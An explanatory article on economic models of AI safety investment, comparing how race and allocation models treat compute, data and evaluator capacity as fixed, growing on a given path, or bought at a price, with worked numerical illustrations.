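# Fixed or responsive inputs in economic models of AI safety investment: compute, data and evaluators

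## What the models divide, and what makes supply fixed or responsive

Economic models of AI safety investment are simplified mathematical accounts of how much AI developers spend on preventing disaster. Developers are companies or state projects working on frontier AI models. They compete for a prize that goes mostly or wholly to whoever arrives first. The winning system may cause a catastrophe, which usually hurts every developer, not just the winner. In most of the models, each developer also divides a scarce resource between safety work and capability work. Safety work is research, testing and evaluation meant to lower the chance of serious harm. Capability work, which some papers call "speed" or "performance", is research and training meant to make models stronger or bring them out sooner. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago summary of one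 such model, says that whatever a firm spends on moving faster is lost to safety.

The models make different assumptions about the supply of the scarce input. A developer may have a fixed amount or be able to buy more, and the world's total may or may not grow when developers pay more. These assumptions matter because a developer that must take chips away from its next model to run a safety test faces a different choice from one that can order more.

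### A race without inputs

Much of this literature starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which was published in *AI & Society* after circulating as a 2013 technical report. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity" between teams, runs from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

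The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All teams then pick the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team trims its safety by a small amount δ. Its chance of winning goes up by δ/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains δ*se*/μ. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ, which costs δ/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

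*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that μ and *e* are both 1. With two teams, each chooses *s* = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five, each chooses 0.2 and the probability rises to 80 percent. Doubling μ to 2 brings two teams back to total safety, because skimping then gives too small an advantage. With two teams and μ back at 1, information about capabilities raises the probability of disaster from one half to two thirds, whether teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's.

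The teams choose only *s*. The model has no budgets, prices or sellers, and the only drawback of more safety for a team is that it may fall behind in the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets *c* as the speed a firm could reach with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. On that reading, firms have resources but cannot get more of them. The model therefore cannot show, for example, what happens to safety when chips become more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, object that race models of this kind treat capabilities as "exogenously endowed by nature", when real developers have to buy them.

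Some models still leave out inputs, which is adequate for some questions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a development speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and the danger depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold. This model can be used to study when rivals can agree to slow down, but not whether additional chips would go to safety.

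### Compute, data and evaluator capacity

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run them and do research on them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the same chips serve customers, capability research and safety research, so each use leaves less compute for the others. Safety work can use a lot of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20 percent extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If, for illustration, such an overhead applied to everything a developer does, a developer with 100 units of compute and no way to get more would have to cut its other work to about 83 units. A developer that could buy 20 more units would pay for them and keep its other work at 100.

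Data means the text, code, images and practice tasks a model learns from. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 Anthropic was reworking the data for the first stage of training, along with the environments in which its models learn by trial and reward, to bring the models' behaviour closer to human values. The people who did that work could have collected harder programming problems instead. Data differs from chips in that two teams can use the same data set at the same time. The scarce part is the effort of making, licensing or cleaning it.

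An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices, and evaluator capacity is how much of this testing can happen in a given period. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Badges and laptops are cheap, but people who know what to look for are harder to supply, and each can work in only one company's office at a time.

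A shortage of one input matters less if another can replace it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in producing the same output. It is high if, for example, automated monitoring can easily replace a human tester, and zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

### Opportunity cost and supply elasticity

The opportunity cost of an input is what a unit of it would have earned in its best other use, and it exists even where no money changes hands. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the paper that those working on things other than language models were often refused or got too little. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed the wider picture and said that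 long-term research still took most of the company's compute. If OpenAI had granted a request it refused, the opportunity cost would have been the language-model experiment that the same chips could have run. Opportunity cost applies to an input, so it differs from what the literature calls the safety tax, which is the performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe.

A little notation makes the link with supply clear. Let *V*(*S*, *C*) be the value to a developer of putting *S* units of compute into safety work and *C* into capability work. If its total is stuck at *X*, it does best where the last unit is worth the same in both uses:

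∂*V*/∂*S* = ∂*V*/∂*C* = λ, with *S* + *C* = *X*.

Here λ is the opportunity cost, and it comes out of the model: a bigger prize for being first pushes it up. If the developer can instead buy any amount at a price *r*, it does best where

∂*V*/∂*S* = ∂*V*/∂*C* = *r*.

The last unit is again equally valuable in both uses, but its value now depends on a price that does not change with the size of the prize.

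Whether a market is closer to the first case or the second depends on its supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent, over a stated period:

ε = (Δ*Q*/*Q*) ÷ (Δ*P*/*P*).

Suppose a market supplies 1,000 units of chip time at $2.00 a unit, and strong demand raises the price by 10 percent, to $2.20. If sellers offer 1,020 units a year later, the quantity has risen by 2 percent and the one-year elasticity is 0.2. If the higher price lasts and they offer 1,150 units after five years, the five-year elasticity is 1.5. An elasticity means very little without a stated period, since a factory that takes more than a year to build may well be running within five.

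The formula also assumes that only the price has changed. If chipmakers find a cheaper process, the quantity rises while the price falls, and dividing one change by the other gives a negative number that doesn't measure how sellers respond to higher prices. So a fast-growing stock of chips doesn't by itself show that supply elasticity is high.

### Four assumptions about the total

The simplest assumption is that supply is fixed, so the total is the same at any price and its elasticity is zero. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make this assumption about the pool of industry resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

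A second assumption lets the total grow, but along a given path that ignores prices, policy and what developers do. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months regardless, which makes it eight times as large after a year and a half. It is tempting to call this responsive supply, and it is nothing of the kind. On any given date the elasticity is still zero, and a developer that offers double the price in March gets no more chips into the world in March. Yet a given path is not the same as fixed supply either, because waiting brings more compute. Gan's developers take 18 months to cross the most dangerous stretch of AI progress when they put half their compute into capability research. Halving that share delays them only to 22.1 months, since they do the later work with far more chips. Keep Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles its pace, but freeze the total at a level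 that also gives 18 months at full speed, and the same cut would delay them to about 25.5 months. (The last figure is an illustration worked out for comparison; Gan does not report it.)

In a third group of models, developers can buy as much of an input as they like at a price they cannot affect, so each buyer faces infinitely elastic supply. Jensen and colleagues treat compute this way. The assumption is mild for a start-up renting a few hundred chips, but much stronger when it applies to every developer in the model, because it then implies that the whole industry could double its orders without making chips more expensive.

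Between these extremes lies supply that responds in part, with an elasticity above zero and short of infinity. Buyers can get more, but only by paying more. With a constant elasticity the price follows

*P* = *P*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(1/ε),

so at ε = 0.5 a 10 percent larger total needs a price 21 percent higher, and the bill for the whole amount rises by a third. One common reason is adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding a stock of capital quickly: a data centre finished in one year costs more than the same building finished in three.

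These assumptions imply different amounts of displacement, which is the part of an input added to safety work that comes out of other uses instead of new supply. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Those resources were displaced from other work. When a buyer purchases a small extra amount on the market, the displaced share is roughly η/(ε + η), where η is the percentage by which other users cut back when the price rises by one percent. The table applies this to ten extra units of compute for safety work, and its last row uses ε = 0.5 and η = 1 as an illustration.

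| Assumption | Total supply | Supply elasticity | Where ten extra units come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | *Q* is constant | 0 | All ten from other uses |
| Given path | *Q* grows with time only | 0 at each date | All ten from other uses at that date |
| Purchase at a given price | Any *Q* at price *r* | Infinite | All ten from new supply |
| Partial response | *Q* rises with *P* | Between 0 and infinity | About 3.3 from new supply, 6.7 from other uses |

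### Choosing effort, and buying more than a rival

A model can let firms choose their safety effort freely while holding the total input fixed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the pool is constant and each firm decides how to split what it has. Gan's model is nearly the reverse, since the total grows while safety's share stays fixed during the race. Developers choose only how much goes to capability research, and the rest goes to customers. Safety can be what economists call "endogenous" (decided within the model) whether or not supply is.

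The supply of labour to safety work can be very responsive even when the total supply of labour is fixed. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. None of this required an increase in the total number of engineers. Safety work starts from a small base, which leaves plenty of room for such moves. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four large developers. Three of the four companies called the estimates too low, and the count is certainly rough because it relies on LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. If it is accurate, moving 100 people to safety work would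 raise safety staffing at the four companies by 27 percent and cut all other staffing by about 1 percent.

Something similar happens between one developer and its industry. A developer can get more chips by outbidding its rivals even if no factory makes an extra one. If it buys a share *m* of the total, the supply elasticity it faces on its own is

ε(developer) = [ε + (1 − *m*)η] / *m*.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the industry's supply is completely fixed, so that ε = 0, and that η = 1. A developer with 100 of the industry's 1,000 units faces a supply elasticity of 9. It can get to 110 units by raising the price about 1.1 percent, which leads the other developers to give up ten units between them. To that developer, supply looks almost unlimited at the current price. For a developer that already holds half the total, the elasticity falls to 1. If all the developers want 10 percent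 more at once, they bid up the price but still end the year with 1,000 units between them.

The same goes for evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This does not show that five developers could have arranged such reviews in the same month. Similarly, a company doubling its chips in a year does not prove that the industry's supply is responsive, because its accounts would look the same if its rivals had been unable to get chips.

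## The case for taking total resources as given

The best reason to treat total resources as given is that many of the choices that matter for safety happen faster than the total can change. A developer decides how long to test a model, or whether to delay its release, within weeks or months. The chips for that period are already running or on order, and most of the staff are already employed. An executive who wants another thousand chips for safety tests next month will probably have to take them from someone else in the company.

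Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, argues for taking total compute as given. Gan cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, which a company must give the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to Gan, Anthropic states there that it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the chips go into use. Anthropic also describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. A developer may also depend heavily on one supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's reported costs of $34 billion in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

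Anthropic also told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, which would be hard to explain if it could buy any amount at the going price. Gan infers that Anthropic holds back chips that customers would pay to use, and so values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, the price of renting a chip understates the opportunity cost of a safety test. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company about to sell shares has an incentive to describe demand as strong.

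The argument for treating staff as given rests more on common sense than on figures. A new safety researcher has to leave another job and then learn how the developer's systems work. When Anthropic strengthened its safety teams late in 2026, it moved existing engineers onto them. Hiring from a rival is quicker than training someone new, but it doesn't increase the total number of people in the industry.

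Policy proposals also often set shares of a total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. Because the pledge covered only compute secured to date, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total if that total grew. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units at the time and that its total then doubled every six months. Two years later it would have 1,600 units, and the whole pledge of 20 units would equal 1.25 percent of them.

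### A fixed pool divided among rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a fixed pool of resources to model competition among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or beyond human level. Safety work lowers the risk of "doom" but delays a firm's arrival at AGI. When more firms share the pool, a larger part goes to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in doom rises.

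Each firm expects to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

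A small game can show how these results fit together. Its functional forms are invented for illustration and need not match those in the paper. Each of *n* firms has *r* units of resources and puts a share *a* into speed and the rest into safety. AGI arrives at a rate equal to everything the firms put into speed, and a firm's chance of being first is its part of that amount. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *a*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future, and the units of resources are chosen so that the discount rate is 1. Firm *i* then expects

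*U*ᵢ = *r*[*a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) − Σ*a*ⱼ²] / (1 + *r*Σ*a*ⱼ),

where the sums run over all the firms. If every firm makes its best reply to the others, they all choose the same *a*, which solves

(3*n* − 1)*a*² − (*n* − 1 − 4/*r*)*a* − 1/*r* = 0.

If two firms split a fixed pool of 10 units equally, each puts 22 percent of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster is also 22 percent. If five firms split the same pool, each puts in 27 percent. With two firms, each wins half the time and will often have to live with the unsafe system it built, so it has a strong reason to be careful. That reason is weaker with five firms because each wins only one time in five, and each can also take the prize from more rivals by hurrying.

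The next table varies each firm's resources instead of dividing a fixed pool. It uses the same illustrative game, and each percentage is both the share of resources devoted to speed and the risk of disaster.

| Number of firms | 1 unit per firm | 10 units per firm | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | Positive |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | Zero |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | Negative |

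The critical market size here is three. With two firms, each hurries partly to enjoy the benefits of AGI sooner. Richer firms will reach AGI soon anyway, so they have less reason to hurry and put a larger share of their resources into safety. With five firms, AGI is bad on average, so each firm has some reason to slow down to postpone it. But slowing down delays AGI less when the other four firms are rich enough to reach it quickly themselves, so more resources lead to more risk.

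In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. This matters for proposals to tax or restrict compute. UChicago Harris reports that in an industry with few firms, additional resources may improve safety because developers can then put more into safety as well as capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see possible benefits in a cautious public project and in firms credibly committing to slower development.

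An economist who takes total resources as given can still change the pool, or the amount each firm has, and compare the results. The firms in the model cannot change either amount themselves, and a newcomer that shares a fixed pool adds no chips to it. The assumption separates competition's effect on how resources are divided from its effect on their total amount. It suits studies of how rivals use what they have, but is much less suitable for predicting how large the industry will become.

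### One developer's compute, growing on a given path

Gan's allocation model has a single developer and a regulator. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At each moment the developer divides its compute into shares for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), with

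*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The total follows the same given path as in Gan's race model, doubling every six months. The regulator can change the shares but not the total.

Five percent is an assumption, though Gan compares it with Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. That estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. No better figure exists because, according to Anthropic's filing, the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The share of all compute would also be lower than 6 percent if safety work were counted only within research. If research took, say, 70 percent of Anthropic's total compute, safety would get about 4 percent of the total.

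With safety's share this small, expanding it can have little effect on other research, even if total compute is fixed. Suppose a developer doubled safety from 6 to 12 percent of its research compute without getting any more chips. Its other research would fall from 94 to 88 percent, a cut of about 6 percent. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so it would slow by only about 3 percent. This example is illustrative and does not describe Anthropic's plans.

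Safety research in the model builds a stock of knowledge, which lowers the danger from every later system. The speed of learning, relative to the reference case, is

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Half of the safety learning in Gan's model needs no dedicated compute, and Gan suggests lessons from studying models already in use as an example. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling safety's share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The formula uses safety's share of compute and ignores the number of chips, which is a strong assumption when the total is growing this fast. In one variant, Gan lets safety learning grow with the amount of compute instead. With about 14.5 percent of compute in safety, that variant gives a modelled probability of catastrophe of about 35 percent, compared with about 58 percent for a similar share in the main version.

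#### Who should give up the compute

The regulator wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe, which in this model means losing control of AI. It accepts a limited loss of services to customers and a delay of at most 12 months to any stage of capability. Services rise with the square root of customers' compute, so if their share falls from 45 percent to *i*, they lose a fraction 1 − √(*i*/0.45) of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Gan's main case limits this loss to 11.5 percent, so customers keep at least 0.45 × 0.885² = 35.2 percent of compute, and up to 14.8 percent can go to safety without any cut to capability research.

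Taking compute from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days, for each percentage point taken. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage, but the developer also spends longer at each stage. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of compute taken from research still reduces danger 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, and perhaps for the half of all compute that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period is over.

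Which source takes fewer services from customers therefore depends on how much of that compute they could use. Gan measures services in index units, and customers receive 31.3 units over the takeoff period at full speed. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
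|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95 percent after the takeoff period, and taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and taking the extra compute from capability research sacrifices less. The two sacrifices are equal when customers end up with 63.5 percent.

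That threshold is much less robust than its precision implies, because it applies to one allocation and one limit on lost services. When the limit is 34.5 percent, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so taking more from research sacrifices less however much customers could use later. The threshold falls to 36.5 percent if the value of services grows in direct proportion to compute and model quality, and rises to 239.9 percent if it grows only with their fourth root. Gan describes the choice between these assumptions as a decision about how to value services, not an estimate.

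The share of compute that goes to research also matters. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of the total, cutting it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of extra safety compute in every case. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went towards paying customers. At least 73 percent went elsewhere, and Gan concludes that on those accounts extra safety compute should come from capability work. But the 73 percent also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research may take less than 64 percent, as Gan acknowledges. A year earlier, the same calculation gave at least 62 percent, just below the threshold.

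#### From 75 to 51 percent

When the compute for safety research is taken from customer services and its share is held at 14.8 percent, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Varying the share over time lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The best plan that Gan tested starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces that share in steps, returning to 5 percent halfway along the scale of capability. The advantage of starting high follows partly from the path of compute and capability that the model takes as given. Early on, there are fewer chips and the AI models are weaker, so customers lose little when safety takes a large share, and knowledge gained then protects against nearly all the danger still to come.

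The 75 percent figure is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the risk is about 40 percent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this second figure as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. This implies that a year of safety work at the reference share removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. No experiment supports such rapid progress. Gan describes the numbers as the implications of one scenario's judgments, not as estimates.

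Some results depend less than others on those judgments. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent. The plan cuts cumulative hazard roughly in half in both cases, and the threshold remains 63.5 percent. Under different assumptions about when the danger occurs, the threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent. The size of the reduction is less robust, because it depends on safety research being productive and on the danger ending with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger at the end of that period continues afterwards, devoting a constant 14.5 percent of compute to safety still leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe.

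### Scientists, and safety that comes with time

Growth models of existential risk also take total resources as given, but for a whole society. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, as Gan describes it, divides scientists between work that raises consumption and work that adds to a stock of safety technology. A whole society has no rivals to hire scientists from, and training more takes years. If people value extra consumption less and less as they grow richer, scientists in the model shift towards safety work over time.

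Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replace the scientists with a level of technology, *A*, that grows at a constant rate. A planner allows consumption of *C* = *Ax* and can choose an *x* below 1 to make life safer. The risk of catastrophe in each period is

δ = δ₀*A*^α*x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, halving *x* when technology quadruples leaves risk unchanged and still doubles consumption. A rich society can therefore give up some consumption for safety and still grow richer. Under the best policy, risk may rise at first, while people are poor and eager to consume, and fall later, when they have more to lose.

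In these growth models, the resources devoted to safety grow over time relative to other uses, while in Gan's model they start high and fall relative to the compute that serves customers. All of these models take the path of total resources as given. Their results differ partly because Gan weights a unit of customer services equally at every date, and partly because the danger in Gan's main version ends with the takeoff period. Taking the total as given therefore does little to settle how much of it should go to safety.

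Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which two players decide when to deploy. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Suppose *B* is the prize minus the cost of deploying, *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *D* is the damage to each player. In a simplified version without the timing that makes up most of Tan's model, the leader expects *B* − *pD* and the other player expects −*pD*. The difference is *B*, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

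If, for example, the prize *B* is 8 and the expected damage *pD* is 15, deploying first is worth −7 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −15, so each player wants to be first. If *pD* doubles to 30, the values become −22 and −30, and each player still wants to be first. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the damage grows. In the two-player game, making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2*D* would eliminate this region, as would sharing enough of the prize with the loser.

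Tan's players appear to have no way of speeding up safety research, so they can only get a safer system by waiting. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, a proposed extension, adds a tax that pays for alignment research and so makes the rate of safety learning depend on what happens in the model. This suggests that Tan takes the rate as given, which would help to explain why the damage, *D*, drops out of the gain from going first. If the players could spend resources on safety, their systems might carry different risks, and the gain would become *B* + (*p*(rival) − *p*(own))*D*. With *B* = 8, *D* = 100, a 30 percent risk from the player's own system and a 10 percent risk from the rival's, the gain is −12, so the less careful player would prefer to let the other go first.

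### What happens when the total can respond

The case for treating compute as unaffected by policy in Gan's model is that every plan finishes within 30 months, and developers buy compute well before they use it. Gan argues that a developer with chips it cannot use would eventually order fewer, but only after the period over which the model compares plans. The obvious objection is that developers do buy more chips, and Gan lists compute that grows regardless of policy among the model's limits.

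This defence is convincing for a choice made next month but less so for a plan that runs for two and a half years, because some multi-year commitments will end during that time and a developer can sign new ones. It also mainly addresses developers with too much compute, while safety work is more likely to leave them with too little. If a regulator announced a safety share two years in advance, a developer could order extra chips to protect its capability research, and some of the compute for safety work would then come from new supply.

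Lost revenue could instead slow the growth of total compute. Gan's model has no prices, so the developer earns no less when it serves its customers less, and moving compute from customers to safety causes no delay. In practice, the developer may earn less and buy fewer chips, which would slow capability research. As another illustration, if compute then doubled every seven months instead of six, the takeoff period in Gan's equations would end after about 19 months instead of 18. Gan finds a similar delay, 1.17 months, under a plan that cuts capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent.

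Gan writes that a model would need investment, the time it takes to build, revenue from customers, and a developer with its own reasons to comply or not in order to study such responses. Each of these also adds quantities to estimate, such as how much revenue a developer loses when it serves customers less, and how soon that loss affects its chip orders.

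## The case for inputs that developers buy at a price

A developer that needs more compute can raise money and order it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme. Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deal, promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

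Anthropic also had plenty of cash. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to its registration statement, quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on the thezvi blog. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

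A developer that buys inputs at a price can choose its amounts of safety work and capability work separately, buying each extra unit only if it is worth its price. Suppose *S* units of safety compute bring a developer a benefit of 4√*S*, *C* units of capability compute bring 20√*C*, and every unit costs 1. The developer buys 4 units for safety and 100 for capability, because at those amounts the last unit in each use is worth exactly 1. If customers then come to value safety twice as much, the developer buys 16 units for safety and still buys 100 for capability. If its total were fixed at 104 units, it would instead raise safety to 14.3 and cut capability to 89.7.

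Customers may well pay more for a safer AI model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a provider's model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Fines and audits also increase its investment, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise safety and profits at public expense.

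### Safety and performance from purchased compute

Jensen and colleagues built a race on this assumption. Each developer buys as much compute as it likes at a price *r* per unit, and puts *X*ₚ units into performance and *X*ₛ into safety. Performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, are then

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. A 1 percent increase in capability compute raises performance by β percent, and a 1 percent increase in safety compute raises safety by α percent if performance stays the same. Safety, *s*, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is *s*/(1 + *s*). If *s* = 9, that probability is 90 percent.

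The parameter θ sets the size of the safety tax. If performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same, safety falls by about θ percent. To double performance without becoming less safe, a developer must multiply its safety compute by 2^(θ/α). If α is 0.5, the developer needs twice as much safety compute when θ is 0.5, four times when θ is 1 and eight times when θ is 1.5. A negative θ would mean that better performance makes safety easier to achieve. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax may be low or even negative where customers reject unsafe products, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would.

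A developer's chance of winning is its part of everyone's performance:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σ*p*ⱼ.

A developer that is behind always has some chance of winning, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues the highest score wins automatically. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, each developer loses *d*ᵢ, whoever wins.

Jensen and colleagues add up the risk in two ways. In their main version every developer can cause a disaster, and the probability of avoiding one is the product of the individual probabilities:

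σ = Π *s*ⱼ/(1 + *s*ⱼ).

In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the overall probability of safety is an average weighted by each developer's chance of winning:

σ = Σ *q*ⱼ*s*ⱼ/(1 + *s*ⱼ).

The choice of version makes a large difference to the risk of disaster. If two developers each have *s* = 9, the risk is 19 percent in the main version and 10 percent in the alternative. With five such developers, it is 41 percent in the main version and still 10 percent in the alternative.

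In the main version developer *i* expects

*u*ᵢ = σ*q*ᵢ − (1 − σ)*d*ᵢ − *r*(*X*ₛ,ᵢ + *X*ₚ,ᵢ).

In the alternative version, the developer's own *s*ᵢ/(1 + *s*ᵢ) replaces σ in the first term. Neither version includes a budget or a limit on the number of chips.

### When cheaper compute raises the risk

Substituting the equation for performance into the one for safety gives

*s* = *AB*^(−θ) *X*ₛ^α *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

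Now multiply both amounts of compute by *c*. The new level of safety is

*s*(*cX*ₛ, *cX*ₚ) = *c*^(α − θβ) *s*(*X*ₛ, *X*ₚ).

If α is greater than θβ, a developer that doubles everything becomes safer. If α is smaller, the developer becomes more dangerous, even though it does twice as much safety work. With α = β = 0.5, doubling both amounts raises the odds of safety by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16 percent when θ is 1.5.

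From this, Jensen and colleagues derive their Claim 1, that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. Developers respond to the higher price by buying less compute for both uses. This helps only if weaker, more manageable systems improve safety by more than the reduction in safety work harms it.

Developers do not have to change both uses by the same proportion, so the scaling rule alone doesn't prove the claim. A little algebra shows why the threshold survives. With two identical developers in the main version, each one's best choice satisfies

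*rX*ₛ = (½ + *d*)σα/(1 + *s*)

*rX*ₚ = σβ[¼ − (½ + *d*)θ/(1 + *s*)].

The right-hand sides contain *s* but not the price. Putting them into the equation for safety gives

*s* × *r*^(α − θβ) = *AB*^(−θ) (*rX*ₛ)^α (*rX*ₚ)^(−θβ),

where the price appears only on the left. At θ = α/β its exponent is zero, and the price has no effect on safety at all.

The next table shows an example with α = β = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5. *A* differs between the rows so that the risk of disaster starts at 19 percent in each. The price of compute then halves for both developers.

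| θ | Change in safety compute | Change in capability compute | Risk of disaster after the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +84% | +110% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | +100% | +100% | 19.0% |
| 1.5 | +109% | +79% | 20.1% |

Both uses grow in every row, which would be impossible if the total were fixed. But risk rises only in the row where safety compute increases most, so someone who counted only the chips or dollars going to safety would misjudge that row.

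The sign of the effect depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which performance follows a power law in compute, but admit that much less research exists on safety. They mention Bai and colleagues' (2022) finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. This is weak evidence about θ because it concerns parameter count rather than compute, and because a model that gives harmless answers may still be hard to control.

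### Subsidising one developer

A government or cloud company could also lower the price for only one developer. According to Claim 2, a large enough subsidy of this kind can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 1 as desired, if developers lose something in a disaster (*d* > 0). The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can then spend its cheap compute on safety.

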